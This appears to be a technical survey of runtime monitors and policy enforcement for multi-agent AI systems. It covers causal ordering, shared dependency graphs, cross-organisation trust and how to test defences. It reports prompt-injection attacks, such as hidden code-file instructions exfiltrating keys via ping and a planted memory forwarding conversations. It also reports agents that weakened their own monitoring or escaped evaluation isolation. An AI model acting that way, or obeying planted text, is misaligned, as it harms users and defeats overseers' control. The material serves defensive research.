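Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, proves a general limit on partial views. Write obs(τ) for what a monitor observes of a run τ, and b(τ) for the correct verdict on that run. A monitor that relies only on obs can always give the correct verdict if and only if, for all possible runs τ and τ′:

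obs(τ) = obs(τ′) implies b(τ) = b(τ′)

B's monitor does not meet this condition. Suppose A reads the contract in one run and not in another, but sends B an identical message in both. B's monitor observes the same events each time, although it should block B's email only in the run where A read the contract. It can block both emails, which is safe but wrongly blocks one of them, or allow both and risk a leak.

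Ferrando tested what happens when a monitor can no longer observe part of a system. A LangGraph workflow handled approvals, and a separate tool, connected through MCP, published reports about technical incidents. Each report required an earlier approval for the same incident, and a second monitor checked the report's destination and content. Seven scripted runs contained eight attempts to publish, six of them unsafe.

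| What the approval monitor observed | Unsafe reports published (of 6) | Safe reports blocked (of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Events from the workflow and the tool, separated by incident | 0 | 0 |
| The same events without the incident's identity | 1 | 0 |
| Events from the reporting tool only | 0 | 2 |

Without the incident's identity, the monitor couldn't distinguish an approval for one incident followed by a report on another from an approval and a report for the same incident. With only the tool's events, the monitor never observed an approval, so it blocked both safe reports. The runs were scripted, so the counts illustrate the theorem but don't indicate how often real workflows fail in these ways.

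A partial view can also make a monitor's timing checks unreliable. Another of Ferrando's rules requires an approval within the last six steps the monitor has observed. If a filter discards some events before they reach the monitor, an approval from more than six steps ago can still satisfy the rule.

For the split rule, A's monitor can supply the missing information by attaching one bit to every message. The bit records whether A, or any agent whose messages have reached A, has read a file. When B receives a message with this bit set, B's monitor moves to its "file read" state and blocks the email. The bit is a very simple version of the labels that protect shared memory. Rules that depend on the order of several events need more than one bit, and order is harder to establish between agents than within one.

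### Events without a common clock

Agents on different machines don't share an exact clock, so a log sorted by timestamp may list events in the wrong order. But each agent's own events still have a definite order, and every message is sent before it arrives. In 1978 Leslie Lamport used these two facts to define a causal order. Event e comes before event f if a chain leads from e to f, where each step goes from one event to a later event in the same agent, or from the sending of a message to its arrival. If no chain connects two events in either direction, they are concurrent, and the causal order does not determine which came first.

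Suppose A and B perform three events each and exchange no messages. Each agent's own events must stay in sequence, so an ordering depends only on which three of the six places belong to A. This gives 6! / (3! × 3!) = 20 possible orderings. If A's middle event is reading the file and B's middle event is sending an email, the rule "No Send after FileRead" fails in the 10 orderings where the read comes first and holds in the 10 where the email comes first.

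Now suppose A's last event is sending a message to B, and B's first event is receiving it. Only one ordering remains, and it violates the rule.

Vector clocks let monitors work out the causal order without real time. Each agent keeps one counter for every agent in the workflow. It adds one to its own counter at each event and attaches the full list of counters to every message. An agent that receives a message takes the larger value for each counter and then adds one to its own. In this example, B also drafts a greeting before A's message arrives:

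| Event | Counters (A, B) |
|---|---|
| B drafts a greeting | (0, 1) |
| A reads the contract | (1, 0) |
| A sends B a message | (2, 0) |
| B receives the message | (2, 2) |
| B sends an email | (2, 3) |

One event comes before another if none of its counters is larger and at least one is smaller. Reading the contract, at (1, 0), therefore comes before the email, at (2, 3). The greeting, at (0, 1), is concurrent with reading the contract.

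How a monitor should treat concurrent events depends on the purpose of the rule. If the rule is meant to keep the contract's text inside the workflow, the monitor can let B send an email concurrently with A's reading of the contract, because no recorded message can have carried the text from A to B before B sent the email. This assumes that the agents have no unrecorded channel, such as a shared file.

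A rule against sending after the user cancels is harder to enforce. If the cancellation has reached A but not B, an email that B sends now is concurrent with the cancellation, so the vector clocks cannot show whether the email was sent too late. A monitor that only reports violations can return an inconclusive result, but one that enforces the rule has to allow the email, block it, or wait for more information. Even if B's monitor waits and queries A's monitor, a cancellation may reach A just after A's monitor replies that there is none. To close this gap, the email service itself would have to check for cancellations at the moment of sending, as Zhu and Wang's fence does. Blocking whenever there is doubt is safe, but an attacker who can delay messages could then stop the workflow.

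Limits on totals cause a similar problem. Suppose two agents share a budget of $100 and each requests $60 at the same time. If both monitors check the total before either payment goes through, both will allow their payment because nothing has been spent yet. An ordered log would record the overspending but not prevent it. Ferrando's proof that a monitor prevents violations therefore assumes the system handles checks and their effects one at a time.

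### Rules about what an agent could have known

*Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) accounts for each agent's limited view by letting rules refer only to events in the deciding agent's causal past. These are the events that a chain of messages could have made known to that agent.

In Bollig's example, one agent tests a change to some software, another checks its security, and a third, the committer, decides whether to merge it. The committer may merge only if the tests have passed and, as far as it can know, have not failed since. The condition on the tests is:

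@TestRunner( (status ≠ failed ∧ status ≠ pending) S (status = passed) )

Here @TestRunner means "at the latest event of the testing agent in the committer's causal past", and S means "since". The formula is true if the status was "passed" at some point and has been neither "failed" nor "pending" since. A separate condition requires the test result to be for the version the committer is about to merge.

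The committer does not need the other agents' full histories, because every message carries a vector clock, the current truth value of each part of each rule, and any data the rules compare. The receiving monitor replaces its stored values only with newer ones, so messages can arrive out of order without causing errors. Bollig proved that the monitor's verdict always matches the meaning of the formula, and checked the proof in Lean. In the code review example, the monitor took less than 0.1 milliseconds per event and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message. In a separate measurement, increasing the number of agents from 2 to 32 raised the added data from 1.1 to 17 kilobytes.

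A correct verdict can still lead to a bad merge. Suppose the tests pass, a later test fails, and the committer decides before the failure report arrives. The condition is true in the committer's causal past, so the committer merges the faulty change. A central monitor with a complete log would have blocked the merge. The logic guarantees that the committer's decision reflects all the information that has reached its monitor, which is weaker than a guarantee that no faulty change gets merged. Bollig does not model an attacker, but one who could delay the failure report could presumably cause such a merge.

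A rule that contains "not" can allow an action too early. Until the committer learns of an event at another agent, any comparison that uses that agent's data counts as false. The condition "the security status is cleared" therefore fails before the first report, which is safe. But "the security status is not critical" succeeds, because it negates a false comparison, so a rule with only this condition would allow a merge before any security check. The rule should also require that the committer has learned of at least one event at the security agent, and the logic has a short form for this condition.

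The split rule also contains a "not", since B may send only if its causal past does not include a file read by A. Here the condition should succeed when B has learned of no event at A, because no text from A can have reached B.

Bollig also had the coding agent Codex write rules from short descriptions. All six resulting workflows passed their tests, but in one run Codex first put "since" outside the reference to the other agent, so the rule checked the deciding agent's history instead of the other agent's. Tests that Codex wrote itself revealed the mistake.

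### One graph for all the agents

In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) describe FORGE, a monitor that combines events from all the agents into a shared graph. Each message, tool call and tool result is a node, and an arrow leads from each event to any later event it may have influenced. For example, an arrow leads from every message in a model's prompt to the model's output.

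The policies are in Datalog, a language for querying databases. The split rule takes three lines:

```
AfterRead(e) :- FileRead(e).
AfterRead(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), AfterRead(d).
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), AfterRead(a).
```

The symbol ":-" means "if", and a comma means "and". The middle line lets AfterRead spread along the arrows, however long the chain, so it spreads from A's reading of the contract to A's message and then to B's email, which FORGE blocks. Palumbo and colleagues use a narrower rule of the same form, which blocks an external email only if it depends on both secret data and untrusted text. In the kind of Datalog they use, checking a rule against a finite record always finishes and gives a single answer.

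The monitor works from a copy of the graph that may lag behind events. Before deciding on an action, it waits until the copy includes everything that led to that action. It doesn't have to wait for reports the agent hasn't received yet, so waiting might not prevent the faulty merge in Bollig's example.

FORGE's guarantee assumes complete mediation and a trustworthy trace, which must include the dependencies between events. Recording an unnecessary dependency can cause a false block, and missing one can let a leak through. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions can fail when code bypasses the monitor by opening a network connection directly, or when a function that starts several tasks at once releases messages before the graph has recorded them.

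FORGE was tested on MALADE, a system in which several agents investigate whether a type of drug is linked to a health problem. Each agent needed approval before it queried a US government database of drug labels, and approval from an earlier session did not count. Over 15 runs without FORGE, the agents made 40 unauthorised queries. With FORGE they made none, and all 15 answers were still correct. Average running time rose from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds because agents had to obtain approval and try again after a refusal.

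This is good evidence that the monitor can enforce a rule across agents without ruining their work. It doesn't show how the monitor would fare against an attacker, because the agents had only skipped a step. They also got approval by calling a registration tool, so the rule protects the database only as well as that tool checks requests for approval.

Palumbo and colleagues tested planted instructions on AgentDojo, with a single agent running on GPT-4o. A simple defence that repeats the user's request let 14.1% of attacks succeed. Adding FORGE lowered this to 0.9%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 83.7% to 62.5%. With a policy based on FIDES in the same monitor, 0.6% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed only 33.2% of tasks. The agent completes more tasks under FORGE's own policy because that policy can allow a consequential action even after the agent has read untrusted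 text, if the user asked for the action and its details come from an acceptable source. The attack text was fixed, so these figures don't measure resistance to an adaptive adversary.

Another demonstration concerned a personal assistant that serves several audiences from one shared memory, so the user's manager might learn about a medical appointment. Palumbo and colleagues split the assistant into four agents with separate memories and allowed queries in only four of the twelve possible directions. When the manager's agent asked whether the user, Alex, was free that week, the personal agent drafted a reply that mentioned doctor's appointments and dinner with his parents. FORGE blocked the draft because a language model judged that it revealed why Alex was busy, and the next draft gave only times. Palumbo and colleagues note that this judge could miss a cleverly worded reply. A rule that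 a vice president must approve the release of project data does not need a language model's judgement, because the monitor only has to find a recorded approval in the graph.

### When the other agent belongs to someone else

FORGE depends on an operator who can install it around every agent. If A and B belong to different companies, A's company usually cannot put its software around B, and B's company may not want to share its records. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, the Gradient Institute's report for Australia's industry department, distinguishes agents run by one organisation, agents run by several organisations that have agreed on common rules, and agents that encounter unfamiliar agents on the open internet. When several organisations are involved, their logs, identity systems and monitoring stay separate unless somebody connects them.

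A's company can therefore control what A tells B, but not what B does afterwards. Ferrando's software has the same limit. It can hold back a message to a remote agent, but can only observe the status updates that come back.

The company can still enforce the rule "No Send after FileRead" by treating every message to B as a Send. It does not have to trust B's company to do this, but A cannot tell B anything after reading a file. A narrower rule could cover only confidential files, although A still could not share the contract.

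If B needs the contract, the two companies can agree that B's monitor will enforce the labels that A's monitor attaches. B's monitor then becomes part of the trusted computing base for A's secret, but A's company may be unable to check that it is running or that it applies the agreed rule. Attenuated grants have a similar limit, because they restrict B only at services that check them.

The companies may also have different policies. An action that needs both companies, such as a transfer between their systems, has to satisfy both policies because either company can refuse its part. But B's company can send an email by itself, so only its own policy applies at that point.

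*Risks and Controls* gives an example of a company whose agent negotiates with a supplier's agent over several days. The company authorises its agent to spend $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000. The agent checks its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above $10,000. The company can't reverse the purchase alone and has to use the marketplace's dispute process. A monitor on the buyer's side could have prevented this by checking the current limit just before the agent committed. The marketplace could also require both agents to confirm the terms and allow a cooling-off period, which would give people time to notice a mistake.

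The open internet may have no marketplace to set such rules. *Risks and Controls* advises organisations to assume that any unknown agent may be hostile, however cooperative it seems. They can restrict their own agents to a few safe actions, or establish some trust through voluntary standards and shared identity services, though the paper describes the infrastructure for such trust as largely immature.

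### What a signature proves

When a joint workflow goes wrong, the companies may disagree about what happened. *Risks and Controls* recommends a shared system of identities, a log that reveals tampering, and records that each participant signs. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a digital signature with it, and anyone can verify that the record was signed with that key and has not been altered since.

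A signed record may still be false. *Risks and Controls* notes that a signature commits the participant to the record's accuracy but does not prove that the recorded action took place.

Two companies can also read the same accurate record differently. For example, a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent share an order for coffee with the quantity 18 and the date 03-07-2026. The buyer expects 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier plans to deliver 18 crates on 3 July. Both could sign the order, and it could pass every format check. The companies have to agree on units and date formats in advance to prevent this misunderstanding.

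Signed text can also be harmful. *Risks and Controls* cites a study of Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, that found 506 attempted prompt injections in 72 hours. The platform also let anyone edit existing posts without logging in, so a post could change after somebody had checked it. Signatures would have exposed those edits, but an attacker can still sign a post that contains a planted instruction.

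*Protecting Shared Agent Workflows from Invalidation Attacks* (Li, Chen and Li, 2026) tested how far signatures can protect agents that learn from one another. The agents upload records of completed tasks to a repository. A service turns these records into general recipes, which the paper calls workflows, and other agents download them. An attacker who controls the repository can delete, insert, change or reorder the steps. In one test on maths questions, reordering the steps reduced an agent's accuracy from 83.53% to 10.37%.

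In the proposed defence, each agent signs its records before uploading them. An agent that downloads a recipe also receives some of the signed records behind it and verifies the signatures. The signatures reveal any change to a record, but they do not cover the recipe, which the service writes later. A language model therefore compares each step of the recipe with the records, and the agent accepts the step only if enough records support it. This method detected 79.97% of altered recipes on average, but it also rejected 8% to 23% of genuine ones, depending on the dataset.

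A compromised agent can also sign a false record with its own valid key. The service tries to filter out such records by looking for ones that disagree with the rest. In a test where 90% of the records were valid, the filter classified 92.78% correctly, only slightly better than the 90% it would have achieved by accepting every record. Li and colleagues assume that most agents are honest and do not model attackers who gradually learn to imitate genuine records.

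Signatures on individual records do not reveal whether somebody has withheld other records. Fei and colleagues' gate detects missing user messages by checking the messages against a count that the harness keeps, but two companies may have no harness that both trust. They could exchange signed receipts instead. If B's company signs a receipt for the contract, A's company can later prove that B's company acknowledged receiving it. The receipt can't stop B from emailing the contract to a stranger or prove that B leaked it.

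## What still has to be engineered

Receipts, labels and grants all enforce a decision about what the agents may do, and someone has to make that decision for every new request.

### From a request to a policy

In the example from Christodorescu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to comment on issue 745 on GitLab, a website for managing software, and then to summarise the issue. For the summary, the agent needs to read the issue but not change it.

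The harness could erase the agent's context and derive a new policy from the second request. This is secure, but the agent loses everything it has learned. If the harness keeps the context, that context may include comments by strangers, which could influence a policy writer that reads them. Simply adding the new permissions to the old ones is risky too:

{read 745, comment on 745} ∪ {read 745} = {read 745, comment on 745}

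The user now wants only a summary, but the agent could still post comments while reading strangers' text. Christodorescu and colleagues therefore want policy languages that let software work out how each new policy changes the agent's total authority.

Fei and colleagues give the policy writer only the user's own words, which keeps third parties from influencing the policy. But users rarely name everything a task needs. For example, a user may ask for a summary of issue 745 without mentioning another issue it depends on, which a good summary may also have to cover.

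Users also change their requests during a conversation. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao et al., 2026) turned tasks with checkable answers into conversations of this kind. Across 627 cases, the agents' mean score fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as the conversations contained more outdated and withdrawn information. The agents were carrying out tasks, not writing policies, but a policy writer that reads such a conversation could plausibly make the same mistake and keep a permission the user has withdrawn.

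*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write a policy of permitted tool-call sequences from only the user's request and the tools' documentation. For the request "refund the person who sent me money last week", a plain list of permitted tools must include the payment tool, which allows any payment to anyone. A Sapien policy can require the agent to look up the transactions first, and then to pay only a sender and an amount that appear there. If the user asks the agent to work through a to-do list, Sapien leaves a gap in the policy and fills it after the agent has fetched the list. Anyone who can write to the list can presumably influence that part of the policy.

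To test the policies, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker fully controls the agent, and checked whether each policy permitted any sequence of calls that would carry out the attack. The policies ruled out 93% to 95% of attacks on AgentDojo. On Toolathlon, a benchmark with longer tasks, they ruled out 62% to 85%, about twice as many as lists of permitted tools did. Agents completed nearly as many tasks with Sapien as without it. These results are impressive for such a strict test, but 15% to 38% of the attacks on long tasks remain possible. Vague requests are a particular weakness because they produce broad policies.

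Choosing a policy is easier than writing one. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) relies on each website's developers to supply a library of policies, from which a language model selects the fewest that a task requires. The three models tested selected exactly the right set in 94% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and type of website. In one error, the user wanted to add a sofa under $300 to a wishlist, but the model selected permission to add items to the shopping cart. ceLLMate asks the user to confirm the selection and refuses requests that do not name a website.

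An attacker cannot search for wording that causes such errors, because the model reads only the request and the library. But the attacker can wait for a user whose policy is too broad, like the DelegateGuard grant that included an extra address.

Formal methods can detect some bad policies before anyone uses them. In *ActGov* (2026), a language model drafts and revises policies, and a solver checks that each set preserves fixed rules, such as a ban on network actions based on injected text. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) translates agents' prompts and written policies into Cedar, a language for access rules. On a medical benchmark, the translated policies covered substantially more of the written specification than earlier hand-coded rules. But a solver can prove only that a policy has a formal property, and somebody still has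 to decide whether that property is what the user meant. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats this as an open research problem.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that if a model writes the policy that governs it, a manipulated prompt could give the model more authority. The review discusses user approval, prepared templates for common tasks, and a formal semantics for permissions in ordinary language, but finds that none yet comes with guarantees. Users also tire of giving approval during long-running work. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) points out that a fixed, narrow grant of authority eventually blocks useful work or leads to repeated confirmations. Software could narrow a grant automatically, but widening one requires a stronger form of approval.

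A solution would have to handle requests that its developers have not seen, including follow-ups and withdrawals. For each request, the policy should allow at least one way to finish the task and no action that the user would reject. A trial has to test both conditions, and people who did not build the system should judge which actions the user would reject.

### Covering every channel

Claude Code once had a reasonable rule requiring human approval for many shell commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but the rule did not cover ping, which checks whether another machine responds. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack in which an instruction hidden in a code file made the agent read secret keys and include them in the address it gave to ping. Looking up that address sent the keys to the attacker's server.

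Plugins add more channels because each one brings its own code. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers offer such tools through directories of vetted products, and an operator can test other tools in a sandbox before giving them real data. Vetting reduces the risk, but a plugin can still open its own network connection.

A monitor can consist of several checkpoints, such as a gateway for tool calls and a proxy for network traffic, if together they cover every relevant action. The gateway receives detailed requests, such as one to email a certain file to Ana, so it can apply precise rules. The proxy may detect only that some program contacted a mail server, but it can block traffic that did not come through the gateway.

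A single call may also combine several actions. *APPA* gives the example of a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outsider. If a monitor checks only what the agent has already read, it allows the call, because the agent has not read the ledger yet. The monitor has to work out which labels the data will carry after the read and check the email against those labels.

Agents that operate a web browser need a different kind of checkpoint. A rule about clicks would have to be something like "the agent may click at position (246, 1023)", but the effect of that click depends on the page and the screen size. Forbidding one way to reach a website also leaves others open. In preliminary experiments by Meng and colleagues, an agent that could not navigate directly to a website searched for it and clicked on the result.

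All of these routes lead to a request from the browser to the website. Adding a login key to a GitLab account, for example, sends the same type of request to the same address, whatever the agent clicked. ceLLMate therefore checks the requests. The website's developers publish an "agent sitemap", which translates requests into named actions such as ViewCart and PlaceOrder, and the policies refer to those names.

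Even a simple policy, such as letting an agent place one order of up to $50, requires care. The monitor must count orders, or the agent could place two of $49 each. The monitor also needs the current total. If the agent adds an item and checks out before the page updates, the monitor will compare an old total with the limit. ceLLMate slows the agent down to give the page time to update.

To test enforcement, Meng and colleagues wrote 12 scripts that behaved like a fully hijacked agent on GitLab. The scripts tried to do things such as delete projects, steal access tokens and add the attacker's keys. ceLLMate blocked all 12 with a policy that allowed the agent only to read and write issues. In a separate test, ceLLMate increased page load time by 7.25% to 15%, depending on the length of the sitemap.

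These scripts attempted only actions that the policy forbade. ceLLMate does not examine what an agent writes in a permitted comment, so it would not stop a secret from leaking there. It does not yet cover WebSockets, which are lasting connections that many sites use for live updates. Their messages often have no public format. An action that the sitemap omits gets no added protection. The system also handles only one request at a time, so it cannot handle the follow-up about issue 745.

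An operator could test coverage by giving an attacker's program control of everything the agents can run, placing a marked file within its reach, and checking whether any part of the file gets out. Coverage is adequate when the surrounding system blocks even the channels nobody thought of by default, because otherwise the operator's list of channels has to be complete.

### Keeping agents away from the monitor

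A monitor outside the model can still be within reach of the agent's tools. An agent that can edit files may be able to edit the policy that restricts it, and one with administrator rights may be able to stop the monitor. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore treats the model as a potential attacker of the trusted computing base and requires every interface the model can reach to withstand hostile use, just as a kernel must withstand any system call from a hostile program.

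This can happen without an outside attacker if an agent treats the monitor as an obstacle to its task. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that its agents had weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks.

Operators can already run a monitor under a separate account, isolate the agents in containers and restrict access to configuration files. But research prototypes often assume this protection without testing it. Tiffany and colleagues assume that nothing can bypass their monitor. Meng and colleagues assume that the agent cannot change browser settings or use developer tools, restrictions that a company's administrators can enforce. Isolation can also fail. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses an incident in which agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations got around their isolation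 through shared infrastructure, and they compromised systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The texts that determine the policy need protection too. ChatGPT's Mac app once stored a planted instruction among its memories, which presumably represented the user's own preferences, and then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker. Sapien's policy writer reads every tool's documentation, so the author of a malicious plugin could try to influence the policy through the plugin's description. Tiffany and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that tools behave as documented.

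Agents that maintain computer systems are the hardest case, because their job includes changing settings. The monitor for such an agent should run where the agent has no credentials, and changing the monitor's policy should require a key that no agent can use. If the monitor stops, the agents should lose access to the outside world. A good test would give attackers all the agents' rights and let them try to edit the policy, silence the alarms or shut the monitor down. The design passes if every attempt fails or halts the workflow.

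### After a refusal

When a monitor blocks an action, the task is still unfinished. Sapien returns the refusal to the agent so that it can correct itself without involving the user. *Environment Steering* (2026) goes further by having a language model write a retry message along with each policy. For example, if a summary of one patient's visit mentions another patient, the policy blocks it and the message can specify what to fix. *Environment Steering* acknowledges that its generated policies can be too strict or too permissive. If a policy wrongly forbids the task itself, the agent can't complete the task by revising its action.

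A run that has touched untrusted data is harder to repair, because its labels only tighten and no further reading can lift a refusal that they caused. *APPA* has the monitor search for a way forward and offer it to the agent. It recognises four kinds of repair:

- The agent completes a step that the rule requires first, such as a verification.
- A person or a program with the authority to do so approves this exact call once.
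- Trusted code transforms the data, for example by removing confidential details.
- The agent does the risky reading in a disposable branch.

The branch is a copy of the conversation that continues separately. Suppose a support agent has to read a public bug report and then update an internal database. If it reads the report directly, it can no longer write to the database. Instead, a branch reads the report and may return only a ticket number, a severity and a component name, the last two each chosen from a fixed list. The harness then discards the branch. As with the yes-or-no answers in FIDES, a planted instruction can falsify the answer but cannot reach the main conversation, and the operator has to decide in advance whether to trust an answer of this form.

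In 1,320 runs with APPA, no attack succeeded, and agents completed 64.2% to 91% of tasks, depending on the model and the benchmark. With one model on simulated office work, task completion fell from 88% to 56.5% without branches, and to 35.0% when the monitor stopped suggesting repairs. The attacks were fixed and the runs repeated only 44 task designs, so the results are stronger evidence for the value of repairs than for resistance to an adaptive adversary.

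Discarding a branch does not reverse its actions. If the branch has sent an email, the recipient still has it. Some actions have a compensating action, such as a refund for a payment or a cancellation for a booking. But a compensating action is itself a tool call, so the policy has to permit it in advance. Suppose an agent books a flight and the monitor then blocks the hotel booking. If the policy permits only bookings, the agent cannot cancel the flight, and if it permits any cancellation, an attacker could use it to cancel other trips. A better policy would permit cancelling only what the agent booked in this run. For actions with no remedy, such as disclosing a contract, the monitor has to check the action before the agent takes it.

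Sometimes the monitor cannot determine whether an action took effect. If a payment succeeds but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, the payment is missing from the record, and a rule that permits only one payment may let the agent pay again. APPA's guarantee therefore requires either checking the result with the bank or giving each payment an idempotency key, a unique number that lets the bank recognise a repeated request.

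Attackers can also exploit refusals. Tiffany and colleagues say that their monitor prevents unauthorised calls but cannot keep an agent working. Planted text that persuades the agent to give up causes no forbidden call, so the monitor has nothing to block. Where reading untrusted text removes permissions, an attacker may be able to stop a day's payments with one email. Reading the text in a disposable branch limits this damage, because the main conversation keeps its permissions if the branch fails. A satisfactory design would limit how much work one hostile document can stop and leave no payment or booking half finished when the monitor intervenes.

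### Two programs that agree

The monitor's own code can contain mistakes. One way to find them is to write the same policy twice and compare the results. Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026), in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, did this for a monitor that checks four rules based on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, covering consent, the purpose of using data, the amount of data used and the right to erasure. One version, in Python, runs alongside the agent. The other is in Rego, a policy language that an auditor can use to check a stored record. The two versions reported the same violations at the same events in all 720 generated traces. A third version, run in MonPoly, agreed with the Python version on all 400 traces compared.

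Checking for this kind of agreement can expose a coding error like the miscount in Metere's gate, because a second program is unlikely to repeat it, but not a mistake in the policy that both programs implement. For example, the consent rule exempts purposes that the operator lists as legitimate interests, such as customer support. If the operator wrongly lists marketing there, both programs will agree to allow marketing emails without consent. *ToolGuardian* (2026) likewise notes that its own deterministic rules can give a wrong answer if they lack an exception.

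Kahani and colleagues call their rules one reasonable reading of the GDPR. To check that reading, they gave a language model the text of the regulation and had it label 251 violations. Its labels matched theirs in every erasure case but in only 71% of consent cases. They attribute the mismatches to real ambiguity about when consent is necessary.

The programs also received the same labels for the personal data in each event, so a wrong label can cause the same error in all of them, as with the engines that checked the STAC chains. With perfect labels, the monitor stopped every violation and blocked no harmless dialogues. When the researchers randomly removed 10% of the labels, the monitor missed up to 12% of violations. When they added wrong labels at the same rate, it blocked up to 16% of harmless dialogues.

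Checking whether a policy is right requires test cases whose expected answers come from people who did not write the policy. Disabling one rule at a time also shows which attacks only that rule stops. When Kahani and colleagues disabled the consent rule, every attack on consent succeeded against two of the four agents. In three other combinations of rule and agent, disabling the rule made no difference because the remaining rules caught the same attacks.

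### The price of a false block

Kahani and colleagues' monitor took a median of 1.8 microseconds per event, which is negligible beside a call to a language model. False blocks take up far more time. If a person needs 30 seconds to review one, that is as long as the monitor would take to check about 17 million events.

Attacks are probably rare in most workflows, so nearly all of these reviews will concern legitimate work. Suppose an attacker targets one run in 10,000, and the monitor wrongly stops 1% of the others. A reviewer would have to work through about 100 false blocks to find one attack. The Frontier Model Forum warns that people may click through approval requests without reading them, which creates an illusion of oversight. Evaluations of a monitor should therefore include abandoned tasks, approvals per task, and how often reviewers notice an attack among the harmless requests.

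### What a convincing test needs

Testing has to use a live workflow, because recordings cannot show how an agent responds to a refusal and often lack the approvals and timestamps needed to check a rule. For the contract workflow, the test would include real delegation, shared memory and a user who changes or cancels the request partway through.

The test also needs legitimate tasks, including some that look suspicious. Kahani and colleagues included harmless conversations in which users volunteered sensitive information, such as their address. Their monitor allowed all of these when its labels were perfect, while a simple filter for sensitive fields blocked all of them for the banking agent. Researchers should count the tasks that agents complete both correctly and safely.

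Finally, tests need an attacker who knows the monitor and revises the attack, because a defence that does well against fixed attacks can still fail against adaptive ones. Meng and colleagues found that the fixed attacks in WASP, a benchmark for browser agents, succeeded less than 17% of the time against one undefended model and less than 7% against the others, which makes them a poor test of a defence. Kahani and colleagues also used prepared attack prompts and left testing against an attacker who responds to blocks for future work.

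Meng and colleagues replaced the agent with a program that obeys the attacker, which removes the need to find the right wording. Tiffany and colleagues' analysis is stricter because it searches for any permitted sequence of calls that achieves the attacker's goal. If none exists, rewording the planted text cannot help the attacker reach that goal through the monitored tools. But the analysis assumes complete mediation and tamper resistance, so a live test should also let the attacker try to use unlisted channels, forge records and change the monitor's settings.

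In *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration*, Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu (2026) propose a method that could form part of such a test for several agents. Software makes small changes to the inputs and introduces faults, such as a service that times out or returns old data, and searches within a fixed budget for a combination that breaks a rule. It saves each failure as a replayable record that identifies the first broken rule, and counts how often the monitor allows, rewrites or blocks an action. They have not yet published results. The Frontier Model Forum lists standard adversarial tests for agents among the field's open problems.
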